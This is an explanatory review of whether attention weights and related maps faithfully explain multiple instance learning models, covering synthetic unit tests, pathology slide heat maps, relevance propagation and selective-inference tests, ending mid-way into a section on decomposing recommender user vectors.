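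Ranking words by attention did not reliably match ranking them by leave-one-out, and changing the attention weights did not reliably change the prediction. For movie reviews, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.3 (Kendall's tau). For posts about baseball and hockey, it was 0.05 for one class and 0.14 for the other. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the prediction, and a deliberate search often found very different weights that gave the same result. In one negative review, the model's weights stressed the word "waste" and another set stressed "was", but the model's output was 0.01 with both.

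Those networks read the words in order, so each word's vector contained information about its neighbors. When Jain and Wallace encoded each word separately, as in the three-step design, the correlation with leave-one-out was about 0.375 higher on average. With a linear readout, deleting an item changes the output by a(μ − s)/(1 − a), where a is the item's weight, s is its score, and μ is the weighted average of all scores. This may explain the higher correlation, because deleting an item with a large weight usually changes the output a lot, unless the item's score is close to the average.

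Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. In a trained model, a network computes the weights, but Jain and Wallace had replaced them separately for each document without showing that any trained network would produce the replacements. The average movie review in the data has 179 words, so it is not surprising that many different sets of 179 weights can give the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one.

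They then trained the models with equal weights for all words to test whether attention was necessary. On news articles, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so those data can't settle the dispute. On hospital notes about diabetes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also took the weights from a trained network and fixed them in a simpler network that sees each word alone. For movie reviews, the simpler network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with those from the trained network. They then trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions with weights as different as possible. These weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found, and the simpler network scored only 0.700 with them. The original weights therefore contain information about the words that the alternatives lack. For anemia, however,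 the alternative weights worked as well as the originals (0.932 and 0.931).

The two papers' results are compatible, because attention weights can carry useful information about words in general even if the weights for one document don't show what the model's prediction for that document depended on. But neither paper compared the weights with a known right answer.

### The standard multiple instance assumption

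Bags of digits follow the standard multiple instance assumption, under which a bag is positive if and only if it holds at least one positive item. *In-Context Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) notes that the original formulation also assumes that the items are statistically independent.

Under the multiple-instance rule, a bag is positive if at least one of its items is positive, and negative only if every item is negative. Adding an item can therefore turn a negative bag positive, but never the reverse. *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (Raff and Holt, 2023) gives an example from computer security, where one malicious program makes a computer infected no matter how many harmless programs are on it. A detector that breaks this rule is vulnerable to attackers who hide malicious content by adding harmless content, which has worked against commercial antivirus software.

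A model that scores each item and takes the maximum automatically satisfies the rule. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) notes that this gives all the credit to one item, which can make training unstable. Attention pooling spreads the credit across items, but its design does not enforce the rule.

### Raff and Holt's unit tests

Programmers use unit tests, small checks of one property each, to find errors in software. Raff and Holt designed three such tests for multiple instance models. The most basic one checks the standard assumption:

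- Every item is a list of 16 numbers. All bags contain background items, whose numbers scatter around 0.
- Positive bags also contain one to four positive items, whose numbers either scatter around 1 or scatter more widely around 0.
- In training, every negative bag also contains a decoy, whose numbers are all close to −10. No positive bag contains one.
- In the test, every positive bag contains a decoy and no negative bag does.

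Under the standard assumption, the decoy is irrelevant, so moving it doesn't affect a model that follows that assumption. But the false rule "positive unless there is a decoy" also fits every training bag and is easier to learn, and it gives the wrong answer every time in the test.

Raff and Holt measure success by AUC (another name for AUROC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model fails if its AUC is above 0.5 in training and below 0.5 in the test, which means it has learned a rule that tends to rank new negative bags above positive ones.

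The other two tests use a stricter rule, under which a bag is positive only if it contains two different kinds of item. In the two-kinds test, negative bags contain only one of these kinds, and the decoy moves as before. The frequency test has no decoy. In training, negative bags have one or two items of a single kind, and positive bags have one or two of each. In the test, negative bags have 35 to 40 items of a single kind, which misleads a model that counts such items without telling the kinds apart.

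The table gives the AUC in training, then in the test.

| Model | Standard assumption | Two kinds | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net | 0.998, 1.000 | 0.999, 0.000 (fail) | 0.744, 0.496 (fail) |
| CausalMIL | 0.999, 1.000 | 0.745, 0.500 | 0.752, 0.602 |
| MI-Net | 1.000, 0.000 (fail) | 0.807, 0.827 | 0.992, 1.000 |
| Ilse and colleagues' pooling | 1.000, 0.000 (fail) | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.999, 0.477 (fail) |
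| TransMIL | 1.000, 0.000 (fail) | 0.949, 0.000 (fail) | 0.998, 1.000 |
| GNN-MIL | 1.000, 0.000 (fail) | 0.997, 0.678 | 0.995, 0.000 (fail) |
| Hopfield | 0.495, 0.488 | 0.540, 0.503 | 0.493, 0.515 |
| mi-SVM | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.857, 0.818 | 0.738, 0.054 (fail) |
| MI-SVM | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.887, 0.828 | 0.875, 0.518 |
| SIL | 1.000, 0.998 | 0.861, 0.732 | 0.778, 0.180 (fail) |
| NSK | 1.000, 0.000 (fail) | 0.889, 0.966 | 1.000, 0.000 (fail) |
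| STK | 1.000, 0.000 (fail) | 0.991, 0.000 (fail) | 1.000, 1.000 |
| MICA | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.998, 0.490 (fail) | 0.999, 0.481 (fail) |
| MissSVM | 1.000, 0.551 | 0.943, 0.763 | 0.935, 0.093 (fail) |

The first seven are neural networks, and the others are older methods based on support vector machines. Four widely used networks, including Ilse and colleagues' pooling, went from a perfect ranking in training to a perfectly reversed one in the test of the standard assumption. Raff and Holt also count the Hopfield network as a failure, but it never learned the task, so by their own criterion its result is inconclusive. The two networks that passed were mi-Net, which scores each item and takes the maximum, and CausalMIL, which infers a hidden label for each item.

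Raff and Holt note that none of these models was designed for the stricter rule, so failing the other two tests can mean only that a model is unsuited to it. A maximum over single items, for example, cannot require two kinds of item at once. Some results are also inconclusive. With 10,000 test bags, half of them positive, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.006, so mi-Net's 0.496 in the frequency test is indistinguishable from guessing.

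### Learning from what is missing

A model can learn from the absence of an item. Suppose it gives every ordinary item a score of 1 and the decoy a score of −100, averages the scores, and calls the bag positive if the average is above 0. This rule classifies every training bag correctly, although the model can't recognize a positive item. A model that uses the highest score instead of the average can't learn this rule, because adding a decoy never lowers the highest score.

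Suppose the averaging model receives three harmless items and no decoy. It classifies the bag as positive because the decoy is absent, so assigning credit to the items can't explain the prediction. Leave-one-out gives each item 0 because deleting one changes nothing. Testing each item alone gives each full credit. Attention weights would still add up to 1, so at least one harmless item would look important.

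The same could happen in a hospital. If every healthy slide in an archive carries a blue ink mark from one laboratory, a model can learn to classify any slide without ink as cancerous. Its attention map might still highlight tumors, which would look convincing to a pathologist. The error would show only on a healthy slide without ink or a cancerous slide with it.

Raff and Holt conclude that the accuracy gains of many earlier models are suspect. Their test shows that the designs allow the false rule, but it doesn't show that models in use have learned one, and few real archives contain a signal as clear as the decoy. But *In-Context Multiple Instance Learning* warns that models trained on few labeled bags are prone to such shortcuts. In other tasks, absence is real evidence, so the standard assumption is wrong. For example, a shop that wants to know which customers are leaving needs a model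 that learns from the purchases they have stopped making.

A model can pass the test without following the standard assumption. SIL ignores the assumption by design, treating each item as if it had its bag's label, yet it passed with an AUC of 0.998. MICA also passed, although nothing in it enforces the assumption. Raff and Holt therefore say that the test can only prove a model wrong. They still suggest starting with mi-Net or CausalMIL, but this may hurt performance when training data are scarce. On the digit bags, models that score single items did worse in that case than models that pool vectors.

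### Training attention with counterfactuals

*CAR-MIL* (September 2026) tries to make the weights themselves more informative. It adds a second attention network to ordinary attention pooling, and both share the same item encoder and readout. The main branch predicts the label, and the counterfactual branch looks for a small change in the weights that would undermine this prediction. Training minimizes the sum of three penalties:

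- The first is the usual penalty for wrong predictions by the main branch.
- The second is high unless the main branch supports the correct class more strongly than the counterfactual branch does. Suppose the correct class scores 2 in the main branch and 0 in the counterfactual one, while the other class scores 0 and 1. The differences are 2 and −1, and the penalty is log(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.05. If both branches gave the same scores, it would be log 2, or 0.69.
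- The third grows with the distance between the two branches' attention scores before softmax. One version, called L1, averages the absolute differences, and another compares only the direction of the two lists of scores, using their cosine.

With a linear readout, a small increase in item j's attention score changes the output at a rate of aⱼ(sⱼ − μ), where aⱼ is the item's attention weight, sⱼ is its readout score and μ is the weighted average of the readout scores. For two items with weights 0.9 and 0.1 and readout scores 0 and 10, the rates are −0.9 and 0.9, so changes to their attention scores have equally large but opposite effects despite the different weights. *CAR-MIL* shows that under the L1 penalty, the most efficient small change is concentrated on the items for which these rates are largest in absolute value.

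The paper tests this on two kinds of digit bags. In Four Bags, the class depends on whether a bag contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. In Adjacent Pairs, a bag is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, so a 2 counts as evidence only if the bag also contains a 1 or a 3. Because the rules are known, the researchers could check how well each method finds the digits that support the label and those that oppose it. They measured this by AUPRC on a 100-point scale, averaged over ten runs.

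| Method | Adjacent Pairs, supporting | Adjacent Pairs, both | Four Bags, supporting | Four Bags, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 54.2 | 54.2 | 30.6 | 31.2 |
| Attention pooling, weights | 76.9 | 61.5 | 86.8 | 53.1 |
| Attention pooling, items tested alone | 78.5 | 78.5 | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| Additive MIL, patch scores | 66.7 | 67.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| TransMIL, weights | 81.5 | 61.7 | 81.6 | 51.9 |
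| *CAR-MIL*, weights | 85.7 | 84.6 | 86.8 | 89.7 |

The large gains in the columns for both kinds of evidence are partly due to how ordinary attention was scored. It has no output for opposing evidence, so the researchers reversed its weights. Testing each item alone in an ordinary attention model, without retraining, comes within 2 points of *CAR-MIL* on Four Bags. For supporting digits, *CAR-MIL* ties with ordinary attention on Four Bags. It is clearly better than ordinary attention on Adjacent Pairs, but its lead over TransMIL there is small compared with the variation between runs.

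Additive MIL has exact contributions, yet on Adjacent Pairs its patch scores found the supporting digits only moderately better than random weights did. It also had the lowest AUC for bag labels, 81.0, compared with 94.1 for *CAR-MIL*. The contributions can correctly describe the model's calculation even when it doesn't follow the planted rule. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether the explanation is unfaithful or the model learned something else.

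On five sets of pathology slides, *CAR-MIL* improved most over plain attention on the harder tasks. The cosine version raised the AUC for predicting a gene mutation in lung cancer from 74.0 to 78.1, and balanced accuracy on seven types of breast tissue from 38.2 to 43.1 percent. The mutation scores varied by about 4 points between splits of the data, so that gain is uncertain. No competing attention method was significantly better on any dataset, but this does not show that *CAR-MIL* was significantly better than they were.

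Camelyon16 has expert outlines of tumors, so single patches can be checked too. The L1 version raised the score for finding tumor patches from 93.2 to 94.8, but the cosine version lowered it to 91.7. A model can classify whole slides almost perfectly even when its weights are nearly useless for finding the tumor. TransMIL had the same whole-slide AUC as the L1 version, 99.9, but its weights scored only 28.2 on patches.

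The researchers also removed the highest-ranked patches from breast cancer slides step by step. Confidence fell smoothly with *CAR-MIL* but unevenly with plain attention, which suggests that *CAR-MIL* ranks patches better. However, they ranked *CAR-MIL*'s patches by the difference between its two branches and the plain attention model's by raw attention. The result therefore supports the method as a whole but doesn't show that its main attention weights alone are more faithful.

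### Items that depend on their neighbors

Raff and Holt drew their items independently, but neighboring slices of a brain scan usually look alike, and a lesion often extends over several. Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2025), in *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning*, built artificial bags with this kind of dependence between neighbors. Each bag has 15 to 45 items in a fixed order. Each item has 768 numbers, but only one is informative. In a negative bag, this number has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In a positive bag, its mean is 2 for three consecutive items.

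A single high value is ambiguous here because a negative bag of 45 items contains on average about one value above 2 by chance. Three such values in a row occur by chance in only about one in 2,000 of these bags. Harvey and colleagues know exactly how the bags are generated, so they can calculate the best possible prediction for each one and measure how far a trained model falls short.

Even with 10,000 training bags, mean, maximum and attention pooling had AUROCs at least 0.04 below the best possible, as expected, because these methods ignore neighbors. TransMIL lets all items interact but was still at least 0.03 below. Smooth attention pooling, which makes the vectors of neighboring items more alike before pooling them, was 0.014 below (95 percent confidence interval 0.007 to 0.022).

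The researchers could also set TransMIL's parameters by hand so that it nearly matched the best possible predictions. The design can therefore represent the rule, but training didn't find it. The universality theorems for sets likewise don't guarantee that training will find a rule that a design can represent.

A later study by the same group, *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification* (2026), used longer runs of affected items with a weaker signal in each. TransMIL and smooth attention barely beat mean pooling, and all three were at least 0.04 below the best possible AUROC. According to the study, this may help explain why a plain mean often works well on brain scans, where a dozen or more slices may each show a faint sign of disease.

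### Right label, wrong items

*Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs* (Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes, 2026) used similar bags to check whether attention finds the planted items. Each bag had 20 to 60 items, and in positive bags the informative number rose by 0.5 for 12 consecutive items. The paper also tested the models on CT scans in which radiologists had labeled every slice. The models learned only from labels for whole bags or scans. All values in the table are AUROC, and the last three columns measure how well the weights pick out the positive items within positive bags.

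| Method | Artificial bags, label | Artificial bags, items | Head CT, slices | Chest CT, slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 0.752 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Attention pooling | 0.751 | 0.546 | 0.736 | 0.558 |
| Attention with smoothing | 0.771 | 0.693 | 0.831 | 0.688 |
| Attention with Normal Guidance | 0.751 | 0.541 | 0.871 | 0.866 |
| TransMIL | 0.763 | 0.593 | 0.792 | 0.585 |
| Fixed curve centered on the middle | none | 0.689 | 0.850 | 0.780 |
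| Estimated ceiling | 0.810 | 0.884 | 0.896 | 0.871 |

On the artificial bags, attention pooling predicted labels no better than a plain mean, and its weights identified the planted items only slightly better than chance. This resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's result on news articles. If equal weights work as well as learned ones, training is unlikely to make the weights informative.

A fixed curve that peaks in the middle, regardless of the items, did much better at finding the positive ones. The curve benefits because a run of 12 consecutive items in a bag of 20 always includes the four in the middle, but includes the first item in only one of its nine possible positions. Positive slices in the CT scans are also more common near the middle.

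Normal Guidance, Harvey and colleagues' own method, penalizes weights that depart from a bell curve, but training can still move the curve along the scan and change its width. On the CT scans, the method found positive slices far better than ordinary attention did, and better than the fixed curve did. Harvey and colleagues caution that agreement with radiologists doesn't prove that the highlighted slices caused the prediction. They also leave open what the weights should look like in a negative scan, which has no positive slices.

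High weights are weak evidence even that an item is unusual. *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (2026) proposes a test that compares highly weighted patches with a reference patch and corrects for having used the same data to choose those patches. The correction is needed because about 50 of 1,000 normal patches would appear abnormal by chance at the usual 5 percent level, and a researcher who looks only at the most extreme patches would pick those.

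### When a test suits the method

Planted rules are much simpler than most real ones, and a method can do well because the test matches its assumptions. Taking the maximum is ideal when one positive item is enough, but mi-Net's test AUC fell from 1.000 to 0.000 when the rule required two kinds of item. Methods do better on Four Bags if they find opposing evidence, and *CAR-MIL* was the only model in the comparison with a separate attention branch for such evidence.

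The ranking of two methods on artificial bags can reverse on real data. At finding planted items in artificial bags, attention with smoothing scored 0.693 and attention with Normal Guidance scored 0.541. On head, chest and abdominal CT scans, Normal Guidance was better by 0.04, 0.18 and 0.10 respectively.

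## Checks of attention maps on pathology slides

Real tissue slides contain no planted rule, so researchers check attention maps in other ways. They compare the map with regions that pathologists have outlined, remove the highlighted patches to see how the prediction changes, or test whether the highlighted tissue differs statistically from normal tissue. A map can pass one of these checks and fail another.

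### From a slide to one vector

A scanned slide can have billions of pixels, too many for a network to process at once, so software discards the empty background and cuts the tissue into square patches. A slide usually yields more than 1,000 patches and often more than 10,000 (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024, *xMIL*). An encoder turns each patch into a vector. UNI, a widely used encoder, learned from over 100 million patches without diagnostic labels and outputs 1,024 numbers per patch, so 10,000 patches become about 10 million numbers. Pooling combines the vectors, and the readout turns the result into a diagnosis. The software then colors each patch by its attention weight to produce a heat map.

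Encoders like UNI are called foundation models because many tasks can share them. Researchers usually leave the encoder unchanged and train only the pooling and readout for each diagnosis. A slide-level foundation model also learns the pooling in advance, from large collections of slides, so a hospital needs to train only a small classifier on the finished slide vector. TITAN, which Ding and colleagues published in 2025, arranges the patch vectors in a grid by position, and a transformer condenses the grid into one vector. It first learns to give similar vectors to different crops from the same region, and then to match slides with pathology reports. Prov-GigaPath, from 2024, uses a transformer in which each patch exchanges information with only some of the others, which keeps the computation manageable for very long lists of patches.

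These models make a heat map harder to interpret, partly because each weight applies to a mixture of patches. Also, if the slide model stays unchanged, its internal attention weights are the same whether the hospital's classifier predicts a cancer type or a gene mutation, so a map of those weights can't explain why the classifier gave a particular diagnosis.

### Agreement with pathologists

In *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning*, Li and Su (2026) trained eight models on slide labels alone and compared the models' maps with the expert tumor outlines in Camelyon16. They counted a patch as tumor if at least 1 percent of its area lay inside an outline.

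The two main measures were the Dice score and FROC. The Dice score is twice the overlap between the marked region and the tumor, divided by the sum of their sizes. If a map marks 100 patches, the tumor covers 100, and 40 are in both, the score is 80/200, or 0.4. FROC is the share of tumors found, averaged over several permitted numbers of false alarms per slide. The table shows five of the eight models.

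| Model | Dice | FROC |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 0.412 | 0.395 |
| CLAM | 0.459 | 0.426 |
| TransMIL | 0.103 | 0.487 |
| MHIM-MIL | 0.548 | 0.482 |
| ResTopoMIL, Li and Su's own model | 0.624 | 0.548 |

TransMIL had the lowest Dice score of the eight models but the second-highest FROC. This can happen if a map marks only a few patches inside each tumor. Such a map helps a pathologist find tumors but not measure them.

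ResTopoMIL came first on both measures, but the comparison mixes different kinds of map. ResTopoMIL's map shows how strongly each patch's vector supports the tumor class, whereas the other models' maps show their attention weights or patch scores. Part of ResTopoMIL's lead may come from the kind of map used rather than from a better model.

Even perfect agreement with the outlines would show only that a map is plausible. The map could highlight the tumor while the model bases its diagnosis on something else. The fixed curve that Harvey and colleagues tested agreed well with radiologists without using the images. Agreement also cannot be measured for many of the tasks where an explanation would be most useful. Hense and colleagues point out that models can predict biomarkers, such as gene mutations, for which no visible pattern is known. Pathologists therefore cannot outline the regions to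 compare with the map.

An attention map that matches the tumor outlines poorly can still be useful in an audit. Suppose a model recognizes cancer by one laboratory's staining, and its map highlights stained but healthy tissue. The map scores badly against the outlines, but it correctly shows what the model relies on and so reveals a serious fault for engineers to fix. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, similarly notes that an explanation can be faithful but clinically uninformative if the model relies on a confounder, a feature that merely accompanies the disease in the data.

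### Passing relevance backwards

Hense and colleagues argue that attention weights are poorly suited to many slide tasks. In survival prediction, a strong immune response may indicate longer survival and an aggressive tumor shorter survival. Both regions should receive attention, but the weights are always positive, so the map doesn't show whether a region raised or lowered the predicted survival. Some patches are ambiguous on their own, because a benign growth and a cancer can look alike at that scale. A mutation may also alter the tumor, its surroundings and the healthy tissue, so the model has to combine information from all three.

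They therefore replace the hidden 0-or-1 label of each patch with an evidence score. The score is positive if the patch supports the result, negative if it opposes it and zero if it is irrelevant, and it may depend on the other patches in the slide. To estimate these scores, they adapted layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that starts with the model's output and divides it among the units of each layer, going backwards:

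rᵢ = Σⱼ [qᵢⱼ / Σₖ qₖⱼ] · rⱼ

Here rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in the later layer, and qᵢⱼ is the amount that unit i in the earlier layer contributed to unit j. Unit j passes its relevance back in proportion to these amounts, and k runs over all the units that fed into it. At the pooling step, the method treats the attention weights as fixed numbers.

For example, a slide might have two patches. Patch A has the vector (4, 0) and a weight of 0.75, and patch B has the vector (4, 8) and a weight of 0.25.

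- The pooled vector is (4, 2). Patch A supplied 3 of the 4 in the first coordinate, and patch B supplied the other 1 and all of the second coordinate.
- The readout subtracts three times the second coordinate from the first, so the output is 4 − 6 = −2, a negative diagnosis.
- Going backwards, the first coordinate has a relevance of 4, of which A gets 3 and B gets 1. The second has a relevance of −6, and all of it goes to B.
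- Patch A ends up with 3 and patch B with −5, which add up to −2.

The attention map would highlight A, although B caused the negative diagnosis. Sun and colleagues also warn that patches with little attention can contribute substantially.

The same problem occurred on a real tissue slide from a head and neck tumor. The model wrongly predicted that the tumor was not infected with the human papillomavirus (HPV). The relevance map showed evidence for HPV at the tumor's border but stronger evidence against it inside. A pathologist examined the border and found a higher density of lymphocytes, a type of immune cell often seen in HPV-positive tumors. The attention map did not explain the negative prediction or separate the two regions.

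In a model with a single attention layer and a linear readout, relevance propagation assigns each patch its attention weight times its readout score, possibly plus a share of the constant term. Like that product, the result doesn't predict the effect of deleting a patch. In a model like TransMIL, where patches exchange information, relevance propagation also traces that information back to the patches it came from.

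This method takes little computation because one backward pass scores every patch. Testing each patch alone, or removing one at a time, takes 10,000 runs of the model for 10,000 patches. Hense and colleagues consider an older method, which samples groups of patches to remove, infeasible for large slides because the number of runs grows with the square of the number of patches.

Integrated Gradients is another alternative to attention. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) adapts it to slides. A review, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), advises researchers to report the baseline and number of steps for Integrated Gradients, and the propagation rules for relevance propagation, because these choices can change the map. The review lists highlighting "decision-driving patches" as a strength of attention, but Hense and colleagues dispute that attention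 does this. The review also recommends checking attention maps against regions marked by experts and testing whether the maps stay stable across scanners, stains and hospitals.

### Removing patches in order

Patch removal tests a map against the model's behavior. The researcher removes patches in order, from most to least important according to the map, runs the model after each step and plots the output. If the map correctly ranks the evidence for a diagnosis, the output should fall quickly. The area under the curve summarizes the result, and a smaller area is better.

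The order depends heavily on whether the map has signs. Suppose a model adds up the contributions of four patches, 3, 2, 0 and −4, for an output of 1. Removing them in that order gives outputs of −2, −4, −4 and 0, which average −2.5. An unsigned map that correctly ranks the patches by the size of their effect puts the −4 first, so the output rises to 5 before falling to 2, 0 and 0, which average 1.75. The unsigned map does badly because it doesn't show whether a patch raises or lowers the output, even though it gives the exact size of each patch's effect.

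Hense and colleagues ran removal tests on four slide datasets, covering tumor detection, disease subtypes and biomarkers. They report that relevance propagation consistently beat attention and the other earlier methods, for both attention pooling and TransMIL. Its advantage was largest for transformer models that predict biomarkers. This fits the idea that signs and interactions matter most in such tasks, whereas in tumor detection most of the evidence has the same sign. *xMIL* was a turning point because it tested maps systematically on difficult tasks, whereas earlier work had mostly inspected a few pictures from easy ones, although Hense and colleagues were testing their own new method.

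Removing patches also has problems. A slide that has lost all its tumor patches, or half of its tissue, may look like nothing in the training data, in which case the model's output partly reflects how it handles unfamiliar inputs. Tumor patches can also be redundant. If a slide has 3,000 of them and a few are enough for the diagnosis, removing the first thousand may not change the output, whichever map was used to choose them.

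How a patch is removed can reverse the sign of its effect. Suppose a model averages the cancer scores of four patches, 10, 2, 0 and 0, where the zeros are healthy tissue. The output is 3. Deleting the patch with a score of 2 raises the output to 3.33, which suggests the patch was evidence against cancer, but replacing it with healthy tissue lowers the output to 2.5, which suggests the opposite. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compared seven kinds of map for a transformer that classifies breast MRI and found that the ranking of the methods may depend on how researchers alter the image. Researchers who claim that one map is more faithful than another therefore need to state which alteration they used.

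Researchers can also answer a specific question about a model by changing a slide. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (2024) introduces HIPPO, which modifies a slide's patches to create counterfactual examples, and reports that this exposed biases in attention models. An engineer who suspects that a model overlooks small tumors can test this directly, without ranking all the patches, by adding a few tumor patches to a healthy slide and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

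Neither a relevance map nor a removal curve shows how the model combines regions. A map that highlights a tumor and nearby immune cells looks much the same whether the model needs both or either one is enough. *Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by measuring how closely a model's behavior matches human-readable decision rules. In the HPV example, such a rule might require both tumor tissue and dense lymphocytes.

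### Testing a region that the model picked

A statistical test of a highlighted patch has to correct for how the model picked it. Suppose a measurement has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among normal patches, and the model gives high attention only to patches with values above 2. About 2.3 percent of normal patches exceed 2 by chance. All of them would count as abnormal in an ordinary one-sided test at the 5 percent level, where the cutoff is 1.64.

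The remedy is to compare a selected patch only with normal patches that would also have been selected. For a value of 2.1, the ordinary p-value (the probability of a value at least this high in normal tissue) is 0.018. But 79 percent of the normal values above 2 are above 2.1, so the corrected p-value is 0.79. A value of 3.1 has a corrected p-value of about 0.04 and remains significant.

*Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* applies this idea, selective inference, to attention pooling. The test finds the normal patches most similar to the highlighted one and takes the most central of them as a reference. It then measures the distance between the highlighted patch and the reference in units of the noise. If the two patches differed only by noise and had been chosen without using the data, this distance would follow a chi distribution.

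To correct for the choice, the method varies only the distance between the two patches, moving them closer together and further apart along the line between them. It records the distances at which the model would still highlight the first patch and the search would still choose the same reference. The p-value is the probability of a distance at least as large as the observed one, counting only the recorded distances.

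Picking patches with high attention biases an uncorrected test toward large differences, while picking a similar reference biases it toward small ones. In the ordinary simulations with artificial data, the second effect was stronger, and the uncorrected test gave too few false alarms. When the researchers highlighted only patches above the 99.99th percentile of attention among normal patches, its false alarm rate was far above 5 percent. The corrected test's rate stayed close to 5 percent in both settings.

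The researchers then used Camelyon16, limited to slides from one hospital and to large tumors. They tested patches whose attention exceeded that of 95 percent of patches from a separate group of normal slides. In 30 normal test slides, the corrected test found 11 of 297 highlighted patches (3.7 percent) significant. In nine tumor slides, it found 57.0 percent of 1,962 significant. Bonferroni correction, a simple and very cautious method that multiplies the p-value by the number of possible choices, found only 11.7 percent of those tumor-slide patches significant.

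Some of the highlighted patches in a tumor slide may be healthy, so the 57.0 percent is not a detection rate for tumors. The other 43.0 percent could be tumor tissue that the test missed or healthy tissue. The 5 percent error rate applies to each patch separately, so a map with hundreds of highlighted patches will contain some false alarms.

The exact guarantee requires knowing the true amount of noise, which the researchers knew in the simulations but had to estimate for the slides. It also assumes the noise is equally strong and independent in all 192 numbers that describe a patch, which is doubtful for real tissue. The low false-alarm rate on normal slides is reassuring, but it comes from only 30 slides.

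A statistically significant patch is unusual, but it may not have affected the diagnosis. A fold in the tissue or an ink mark could easily pass the test. A pathologist would still need to identify the tissue, and an engineer would have to change the patch to find out whether the model relied on it.

### Does the model use the arrangement of patches?

A heat map shows each patch at its place on the slide, so a pathologist sees glands, borders and clusters of cells, but the model may have used none of this arrangement. Li and Su tested whether models use it by shuffling the patches' positions while keeping their vectors the same. They call a model spatially blind if shuffling hardly affects it on a task where the arrangement matters. The table shows how the AUC for slide labels changed on breast tissue (BRACS), prostate cancer grading (PANDA) and two types of lung cancer.

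| Model | Breast | Prostate | Lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | +0.0004 | −0.0004 | +0.0002 |
| DS-MIL, a two-branch attention model | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| TransMIL | −0.0025 | −0.0018 | −0.0017 |
| ResTopoMIL | −0.0656 | −0.0374 | −0.0143 |

Attention pooling never receives the patches' positions, so its tiny changes must be measurement noise. TransMIL was designed to use relations between patches, but its overall performance barely dropped. For either model, individual predictions may have shifted more than overall performance did. Shuffling leaves each patch intact, so a model can still use any structure that fits inside a patch, which is about an eighth of a millimeter across.

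Two sets of artificial bags, with 50 digits per bag, test the use of content and position separately. In the first set, the digits are placed at random, and a bag is positive if it contains a 9. Attention pooling scored an AUC of 0.998 and TransMIL 0.995. In the second, every bag contains one each of the digits 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 plus 45 even digits, and a bag is positive if the five odd digits lie close together. Attention pooling scored 0.505 and TransMIL 0.532, barely better than guessing.

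Li and Su attribute this to training. The mix of tissue types is easy to learn because every patch contributes to it, whereas an informative arrangement may involve only a few patches. The correction a network receives during training is proportional to its remaining error. If the mix of tissue already raises the predicted probability for a positive slide from 0.5 to 0.95, the error falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and the part of the network that handles positions receives a correction a tenth as large.

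ResTopoMIL learns in two stages. It first predicts the diagnosis from the proportions of 32 learned tissue types and then freezes this part. A second network, which connects each patch with its eight nearest neighbors, then learns to correct the remaining errors. Training penalizes this network if it gives nearly the same vector for the real slide and a shuffled one. On the digits whose arrangement matters, the model scored 0.987, compared with 0.684 when both parts learned together.

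That comparison is better evidence for the training explanation than TransMIL's failure, because the two versions of ResTopoMIL have the same architecture and differ only in training. TransMIL may never have received enough information about how the patches were arranged, since its original design infers positions only from the order in which patches arrive and folds that sequence into a square whatever the shape of the tissue. But the digit test doesn't confirm the whole training explanation, because every bag has the same mix of digits, so the mix offers no easy shortcut.

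ResTopoMIL's AUC drops sharply after shuffling, partly because its training penalizes insensitivity to positions. On the breast slides, it fell from 0.901 to 0.835, below the 0.881 that attention pooling reached without positions. Most of the drop may therefore come from scrambled positions disrupting the model. The gain from using real positions is smaller. ResTopoMIL beat attention pooling by 0.020 on the breast slides and by 0.012 on the prostate slides (0.943 against 0.931).

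If a model uses attention pooling, scattering the patches at random across the slide would not change any patch's weight. This limits what a pathologist can infer from a highlighted region. Prostate cancer grading depends on how cells form glands, but an attention map that highlights badly formed glands is not enough to confirm that the model grades as a pathologist does.

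## Breaking user vectors into readable parts

An auditor who has only a shop's user vectors has no purchases to inspect or remove, unlike a pathologist or engineer working with the patches that an attention map highlights. Kozaczuk and colleagues propose splitting each vector into a few directions that stand for kinds of shopping, such as buying for a dog or a new baby. Naming the directions requires some customers' purchase histories, but after that the method needs only the vectors. It doesn't change the recommender.

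### Why an average contains patterns

The method assumes that all customers share a list of behavior patterns and that each customer follows only a few of them. Let wₖ be the share of a customer's purchases that come from pattern k, and pₖ(z) the probability of purchase z under that pattern. Each purchase then comes from the mixture

p(z) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(z)

The weights are never negative, and they add up to 1. Let dₖ be the average item vector of purchases from pattern k. A purchase comes from pattern k with probability wₖ, so its expected vector is the sum of all wₖdₖ. The average of a whole history has the same expected value, so the user vector u is approximately

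u ≈ Σₖ wₖ dₖ

Suppose the purchases of dog lovers average (4, 1) and those of new parents average (1, 3). A customer who is 70 percent dog lover and 30 percent new parent has a vector close to 0.7 × (4, 1) + 0.3 × (1, 3) = (3.1, 1.6). If purchases are independent, the random error in this vector shrinks with the square root of the number of purchases, so it is a tenth as large with 500 purchases as with five.

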